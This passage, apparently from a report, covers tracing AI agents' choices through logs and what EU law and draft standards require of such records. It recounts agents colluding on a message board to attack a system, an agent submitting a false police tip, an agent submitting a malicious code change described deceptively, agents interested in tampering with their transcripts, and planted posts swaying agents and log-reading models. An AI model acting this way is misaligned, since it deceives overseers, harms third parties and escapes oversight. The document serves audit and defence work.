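To explain one agent's action, an investigator has to find the messages it had read, identify who wrote them, and then find out what those writers had read. One coordinator agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents passed parts of those assignments on. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

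METR also had a model score each message from 1 to 5 by how much the agent that read it changed its behaviour. In some charts, METR weighted messages by the square of this score, so a 5 counted 25 times as much as a 1. The scores are the model's judgements from reading the transcript, so they are better for choosing which messages to examine than for establishing influence.

A removal test could have provided better evidence, but neither METR nor OpenAI's own researchers could run one on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That is a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but even a complete log isn't enough for a removal test without the model.

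Without such a test, it is hard to separate the influence of messages from causes the agents shared. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Nearly all of them ran on the same model, and many had similar problems. OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An agent with an impossible task might have looked for a way around it without any encouragement. But hundreds of agents turned to the same company soon after one of them posted that an approach worked, and that timing is hard to explain without the messages.

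### Ten weeks in a stored transcript

An unintended action can also go unnoticed because it looks ordinary. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* covers a report Anthropic published in October 2026 on unintended actions by its models. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic found the submission 72 days later, on 28 September. It told the police the week it published the report, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. The police, who had marked the tip as spam, called the delay unacceptable.

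Anthropic had been searching its stored transcripts for most of that time. It began a review on 23 July, then disclosed security incidents going back to April and acknowledged that monitoring its evaluation logs in real time would have revealed them sooner. That review missed a set of transcripts. In September, Anthropic described a much larger two-stage scan of about 481 million transcripts, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first stage had flagged.

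The delay was probably due partly to what the searches were looking for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August, describes monitors that checked for models escaping their test environments or for faults in those environments. The false tip involved neither, because the model had filled in a form on a page it was supposed to visit. Its instructions ruled out actions such as logging in but did not forbid submitting forms, so a search for broken rules could easily have missed it too.

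The installation of K, which broke no rule either, would be just as easy to miss.

### Reading less of the log

A random sample is a good way to estimate how common something is. METR drew 100 messages from the board at random and had a model look for their writers in the transcripts. The model found a likely writer for 99 of them. If those matches are correct, we can be 95% confident that agents outside the transcripts wrote no more than about 5% of the messages.

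Sampling is a poor way to find one particular event. If a reviewer reads 500 of 17,600 actions, which takes more than a working day, the chance that the sample includes one specific action is 500 / 17,600, or 2.8%. Even if ten actions matter, the chance of seeing at least one of them is only

1 − (1 − 10/17,600)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 25%.

Activity can also vary widely from day to day. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* range from 1,130 actions on 13 July to 7,677 on 11 July. A simple random sample would take 44% of its actions from 11 July and only 6% from 10 July, even though a choice made on 10 July might have led to everything that happened on 11 July. A reviewer could instead sample the same number of actions from each day, but would then need to weight each day by its total number of actions before estimating any overall rate.

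A text search is better for tracing a specific choice. A search for K's name will return the note, the forum post, the documentation and the install command, and the earliest result is a good candidate for the source. The search will miss any passage that describes K without naming it.

Searching the transcripts for the channel that carried the influence was much more effective than searching for the harm that resulted. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then searched for the message board's address and found about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. The agents in the combined set had written well over 95% of the messages.

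Grouping similar events also saves time. Hugging Face sorted its 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters. At one a minute, a person could review the clusters in 13 working days, compared with 37 for the individual actions. Grouping whole runs can reveal patterns that no single log contains, such as the link between unsolved tasks and the message board. A team with hundreds of runs like the login task could compare runs in which the agent opened the forum post with runs in which it didn't. If the agent chose K more often after opening the post, the team would have a reason to run a removal test, though the two groups might also differ in other ways.

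If the harness stores trust marks, a program could flag an action for review only if it contains a name or value that first appeared in untrusted text. Flagging every decision that follows an untrusted read would be too broad, because in a long run that is nearly every decision. The program would flag the install command because K's name traces back to the saved note, which is marked "anyone". It would not flag the 24-hour limit, which first appeared in the project policy. Text in the log can't make the program ignore something, because the program only compares strings and marks. But it would miss a post that led the agent to install some package without suggesting which one.

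### Having a model read the log

Even after these steps, there may be far too much left for a person to read. At one transcript a minute, without breaks, the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed would take a person more than 17 years.

Hugging Face used a language model that sorts security alerts to help flag the intrusion. It then used other language models to read the log of more than 17,000 events, build a timeline and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days.

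METR used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to run twelve sweeps over its transcripts, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. For each stretch of a transcript, the model listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another model read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, then wrote up the results. People then read some of the original passages. The whole investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits.

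Each statement in a model's summary should link to the numbered events behind it. An ordinary program can then check that the events exist and that any quoted words appear in them. But a summary with correct links can still leave out what the reviewer needs. For the login run, a model could write "The agent researched session packages and installed K", and the reviewer would learn nothing about the post. It would be better to ask the model to list every text naming K that the agent read before the installation, with each text's event number and author. The reviewer could check most of that list with a text search.

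### How accurate the models were

METR's investigation provides a few measurements of how well models read these logs:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Find the action that wrote each of 100 sampled messages | 93 found; for 6 more, the model found only the likely agent |
| Find the writers of 15 messages about the attack in the early, incomplete transcripts | 3 found; OpenAI's more detailed search later found 6 |
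| Find transcripts with altered tool calls | 96 found, with several known misses |

The 93% is encouraging, but the task was favourable. The model was looking for a specific text, and when one method failed, it tried others. That persistence can matter a lot. In the search for 15 messages, the earlier, less thorough attempt missed half of those OpenAI later found. With so few messages, the true miss rate could be much higher or lower than half.

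Results also depend on how strictly the behavior is defined. Under a strict definition, METR's classifier labeled about 20% of agents as clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Looser definitions raised the figure to about 50%.

None of these tasks involves identifying which input led to a choice. Liu and colleagues came closest to measuring this, and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much better at finding what had led to an unsafe action than at tracing where a value had come from. The runs they used were far shorter than the Hugging Face transcripts. A reviewer who asks a model where K came from should therefore expect a useful lead that is sometimes wrong.

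### Omissions and refusals

Checking the claims in a summary won't reveal what it leaves out. One of METR's models missed a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. An early search for deception missed the altered tool calls entirely. The models also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often did not highlight the most important findings, so the analysis, like the logs, was hard to review.

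Even rare omissions add up in a very large scan. The first stage of Anthropic's scan left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. If one in a million of those contained an action somebody should have known about, the scan would have missed about 470 of them. To estimate the real number, people would have to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

A model may also refuse to read the log. When Hugging Face sent attack records to commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems. METR had similar trouble until OpenAI gave it access without those filters. If a program splits a log into parts and skips any part that a model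 refuses, the summary will leave out the material that most needs attention, so it should list each refusal as a gap.

### When the log influences its reader

A log that contains untrusted inputs is also untrusted. A model that reads the login log will read the full forum post and could be swayed by it, as the agent was. If the post called K "the standard choice for sessions", the model's summary might repeat that as fact, and the reviewer would receive the stranger's claim a third time, after the post and the note. Someone could also plant a post containing instructions for any model that later reads the log.

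METR saw a milder form of this in GPT-5.6 Sol, which often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face with an innocent description. The model that summarised the episode did not make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second model to review the case, that model suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. It treated their approval as real permission, although they had no authority to give it.

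GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR did not notice any lies in the model's analysis, but was not confident that it would have detected one. Using a model from another developer would make the review more independent, although the same text could still mislead that model.

A quarantined model, like those described earlier, would also suit this job. If the program that runs it accepts only event numbers and a few fixed labels as answers, a recommendation of K can't reach the summary. The program can then fill in each event's author and trust mark from the harness's records. A person should read the original text of any event that affects the conclusion.

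### Interfaces for long runs

Better displays can help people navigate a long log. *AgentGUI* (2026) compares a new interface for long runs with an existing dashboard. Eight people used both and answered 14 or 15 questions about each run. On average, they took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. If the interfaces were equally fast, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.023).

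A study of this size can detect a large gain in speed, especially as each person tried both interfaces and half started with each, but it can't show that accuracy stayed the same. *AgentGUI* reports that accuracy was not significantly worse for any of its five types of question, but each type had only about 16 to 24 answers per interface. With 24 answers per interface, a drop from 90% to 75% correct would usually not be statistically significant.

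*Atlas* (2026) also deals with making sense of long runs. People answering its questionnaire rated, on a seven-point scale, which of two interfaces had better supported them in several tasks, including telling what the agent had decided and why, and deciding which parts of the run they would be willing to build on. Both tasks matter to a reviewer of the login change, but the answers record preferences. A person can prefer a display and still accept a wrong result, as happened with the participants who grew more confident in the agent's errors.

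*AgentGUI* asked about the agent's overall activity, how it spent its time, the files it produced, its commands and its errors. Neither its questions nor those in *Atlas* covered whether a person can trace a choice to an untrusted input. *HANSEL* (2026) comes somewhat closer to a reviewer's work. Its participants had five minutes per task to accept or correct a web agent's answer, so the study could record their decisions as well as their opinions.

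Researchers could directly measure how well people trace an agent's choice to its source by planting a recommendation in a long agent run, letting the agent copy it into a note, and asking participants where the choice came from. If 50% of participants answered correctly with one interface and 70% with another, a study would need about 93 people per interface to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

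## What laws and standards require of the record

The EU's AI Act requires some organisations to keep logs of what their AI systems do. It almost certainly doesn't require a log of the run that added the login sessions. Where the Act applies, it rarely specifies the details a reviewer would need to trace a choice like K.

### Duties for high-risk systems

The Act's logging and oversight duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that helps decide whom to hire. Some duties apply to the organisation that puts the system on the market (the provider) and others to the organisation that uses it (the deployer).

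The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help the provider and the deployer spot risks and substantial changes, and monitor how the system works in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

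It is unclear whether an agent's log must also include the source of each input. One could argue that it must, because Article 12 covers events relevant to identifying risks, and text planted on a web page can make an agent dangerous. But lawmakers mentioned input data only for biometric systems, so a company could reasonably conclude that a log of actions is enough for other systems.

A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), goes further and includes the input data, their type and their source among the things a record can contain. But its sample record for a system that helps decide promotions lists each candidate's education, experience and skills without the source of that information. A reviewer couldn't tell whether a manager or a stranger had described the candidate's skills.

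Providers and deployers must each keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change that period. *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duty and also requires deployers to follow the system's instructions for use and to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

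*Article 14*, on human oversight, requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those qualities may not be enough, since none of the IT professionals in the HAT-Lab study noticed that their agent was recommending a malicious package. A screen that named the author of each input would help an overseer interpret the output, but Article 14 doesn't require one.

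*Article 86* also gives people affected by certain decisions the right to have the deployer explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on the person, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

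Suppose an agent screens job applicants and rejects one because of an anonymous forum post. If the post was decisive, it should probably count as a main element of the decision. The employer can mention it only if a record links the post to the rejection. Without such a record, the employer might ask the agent for its reasons and pass on an explanation that leaves out the post.

### Which systems, and from when

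In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU postponed most of these duties through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The Council's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, confirms both new dates.

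The stand-alone systems are those used in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The products include lifts and toys, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

A system already on the market before the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. An employer that bought a hiring agent in 2026 and never changed its design significantly might never have to meet the logging rules.

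The timing of the right to an explanation is less clear. The postponement covers three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but the right is in Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so formally it has applied since August 2026. However, the right concerns high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. A deployer could therefore argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027.

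An ordinary coding agent is very unlikely to be high-risk. Software development isn't one of the listed fields. A system counts as a safety component of a product only if its purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The *Omnibus* excludes systems meant only for user assistance, automation or convenience, which describes most coding agents well.

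Which rules apply depends more on how the agent is used than on its technology. If a company used the same agent to rank its developers for promotion, the employment rules could apply. If the agent instead wrote the login code for a hiring system, that system would have to log its own operation, but this duty doesn't clearly cover the session in which the agent wrote the code. K could then become part of a high-risk system without anyone having to record why the agent chose it.

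The amended Act lists "Agentic AI" among the codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. The code describes a kind of technology an assessor can handle and doesn't make an agent high-risk.

### Standards and drafts

Technical standards could settle what Article 12 leaves open. AESIA names two that were still in development in December 2025, prEN ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging and prEN 18229-1 on logging, transparency and human oversight. The *Omnibus* gives the slow preparation of standards as one reason for postponing the rules. A logging standard would help the reviewer of a run like the login one only if it required logs to record the author of each input as well as the agent's actions.

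A more detailed proposal, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), is a draft format for agent logs submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It has little official standing. On the page for the March version, the IETF lists the draft as an individual submission and does not assign it to any of the IETF's streams for publishing finished documents. The current version, dated 19 August 2026, will expire on 19 February 2027 unless a new one replaces it.

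For high-risk systems, the draft requires software to record the authorisation of any action that changes something outside the agent before the action runs. A log written only afterwards could describe a check that never took place. Under the draft, when the agent has a verified identity, a separate component should write the log and sign it with its own key. This prevents the agent from leaving out its own actions, although the component could still miss actions that don't pass through it.

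But the draft is a poor guide to the law. Sharif attributes the six-month retention period to Article 12, but it comes from Articles 19 and 26. Sharif also writes that Article 12 requires logs to conform to recognised standards, which it doesn't. The August version still gives August 2026 as the starting date for high-risk systems. It also describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life-cycle processes, but AESIA gives its title as "AI System Logging". Developers should check the draft's compliance checklist against the Act before relying on it.

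Other Internet-Drafts focus on who signs the log and who permits an action. In *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the platform that runs the log signs its entries, so an agent can't forge its own record. Another draft on the IETF's site proposes records that link intent, delegation, authorisation and execution. These links could show that the developer asked for login sessions and allowed the agent to install packages, but they include no obvious place to record the stranger who suggested K.

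### The login run in the Agent Audit Trail format

Sharif's format has 12 mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's identity, the type of action and its outcome. Another, called "trust level", records how well the agent's own identity has been verified, from L0 for no verification to L4 for mutual checks with continuous monitoring. A reviewer could easily mistake it for a rating of how trustworthy the input was. An agent verified at L4 could read an anonymous post and install whatever the post recommended, and each record would still show L4.

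Raw inputs and outputs must not appear in the records at all. The log contains only their hashes. For the login run, the main records would look like this:

| Event | What the reviewer could read | What the reviewer could not read |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fetches the forum post | The tool's name, a hash of its arguments and a hash of the result | The post's address, author and text |
| The agent chooses K | The kind of decision and, optionally, the number of alternatives | The names of the alternatives and the agent's reasoning |
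| The agent installs K | The tool's name, a hash of the command and the outcome | The name K |
| The agent sets the time limit | Optionally, an identifier for the project policy | The text of the policy |

A reviewer who already has a copy of the post can compute its hash and compare it with the one in the log. If the two match, the agent's tool returned exactly that text. If they don't, the reviewer learns almost nothing, because even a different page layout would change the hash. The reviewer also couldn't tell from the hashes that the saved note summarises the post.

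The draft lets developers add their own fields, and a mark such as "anyone" contains no raw input. A team could therefore record who might have written each text without logging the text itself, but the draft doesn't require this.

### Why not keep everything?

A complete log of an agent's work can contain customers' emails, medical details and passwords. Sharif's format removes them from the log, which makes it much safer to share with an auditor. The same rule removes the forum post, but the privacy argument for hashing is much weaker for a public web page than for a customer's email.

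Hashing also protects short private values poorly, because they are easy to guess. Sharif writes that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the original data, which is a reasonable claim for a long document but not for a phone number. A ten-digit number has at most 10¹⁰ possible values. If a tool's arguments consist only of that number in a known format, a computer that tests a billion hashes a second will find it within ten seconds. Mixing a secret key into the hash would prevent this, but then only someone with the key could check a text against the log.

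The draft lets a team keep the raw text in a separate system with its own access controls and link it to the log by record number. OpenTelemetry recommends a similar setup for production systems. A reviewer can then start with the log and request only the texts that seem to matter.

### When someone asks for deletion

Under EU data protection law, people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data. The forum post probably contains personal data, since its author's username may identify a person. If the author asks the developer's company to erase the post, the reviewer could lose the main evidence about K.

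In Sharif's format, software replaces the deleted record with a "tombstone". The tombstone keeps the record's number, its time and the reason for deletion. It also keeps the hash of the original record, so that a program checking the chain accepts the change. If the record had a fingerprint of the original content, the tombstone should keep that too, so that a reviewer can test whether another copy of the post is the text the agent read.

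A dishonest operator who controls the log could replace the record of the forum post with a tombstone and cite data protection as the reason. Later records would stay the same, so an outside witness that had stored only the latest hash would not detect the change. The reviewer would know that someone had deleted a record, but not whether anyone had requested the deletion. This would be harder to do if the log linked each tombstone to an erasure request kept by someone other than the operator.

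Erasing the post from one log isn't enough to erase the information, because the saved note repeats part of it and later runs may have copied the note. The links that let a reviewer trace K back to the post would also help the company find every copy.

The rules on deletion may change. The *Omnibus* was part of a package that also includes amendments to the EU's general data protection law, and lawmakers were still negotiating those amendments when the AI changes took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

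### Encrypted text with controlled access

Encryption offers a way to keep the text available without letting everyone read it. One possible arrangement works like this:

1. The harness encrypts each input with a separate key. It stores the encrypted text and puts its hash in the log.
2. Someone outside the development team holds the keys.
3. A reviewer asks for a particular text and gives a reason. The key holder releases that key, and the log records the request.
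4. To erase a text, the key holder destroys its key. The encrypted text and its hash stay in place, so the chain still verifies without a tombstone.

The address, the time and the trust mark can stay readable if they aren't sensitive. The reviewer of the login run would then see that anyone could have written one of the inputs, and would request that text first. To rerun the choice of K, the reviewer would need the keys to everything in the context.

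This arrangement depends heavily on the key holder, who could lose a key or destroy an inconvenient one. Lawyers would have to decide whether destroying a key counts as erasure. If only the username is a problem, it may be better to replace it with a neutral label and keep the rest of the post. The reviewer could still rerun the decision, though with a slightly different context.

Trade secrets need similar controls. A coding agent's log may contain one company's source code and another company's system prompt. The *Omnibus* has a procedure for a related problem. When the EU's AI Office investigates a company, the company can see the Office's file under terms that protect business secrets. The parties negotiate these terms, and the Office sets them if they can't agree. A company and an outside auditor could agree on something similar, such as letting the auditor read the log on the company's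 machines without copying it.

### Records that expire too soon

The six-month duty covers only logs under an organisation's control. If a model company deletes its customers' requests after 30 days and a customer's harness saves only hashes, nobody can read what the agent read once the 30 days are up. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip in its stored transcripts, so deleting them after 30 days would have destroyed that evidence. A team that wants to keep the text for longer has to save it itself.

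Even six months can be too short for an agent with a memory. Suppose the login agent saved its note in January and installed K in September. A company that deletes each log after six months would still have the September log, which includes the note, but not the January log, which links the note to the forum post. Sharif recommends keeping logs of high-risk systems for 12 months after a session ends, but that only postpones the problem. The company could instead store the post's address and trust mark inside the note, or keep the January log for as long as the agent can open the note.

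Reruns also need the original model. None of the articles discussed here requires a company to keep an old model available, so a reviewer could have the complete context and still be unable to test what influenced the choice.

The table sets the reviewer's questions against the Act's duties for high-risk systems and the fields in Sharif's draft, which nobody has to follow.

| Question | Record needed | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Agent Audit Trail draft |
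|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent read? | The exact context, with the time of each input | Automatic event logs, but input data only for matches in remote biometric identification | Hashes of tool arguments and results |
| Who could have written it? | The source and trust mark of each input, including saved notes | No explicit rule; AESIA's guide suggests recording the source | No field; "trust level" describes the agent |
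| Did it matter? | The full context, the model version and settings, and the results of reruns | No rule on reruns; some affected people can ask for the main elements of a decision | No field for influence; a hash of the agent's reasoning is optional |
| Was it allowed to matter? | The rule that applies, who may change it, and which sources may settle the choice | No rule on sources; overseers must be able to override the output | Authorisation of some actions; a reference to the governing policy is optional |
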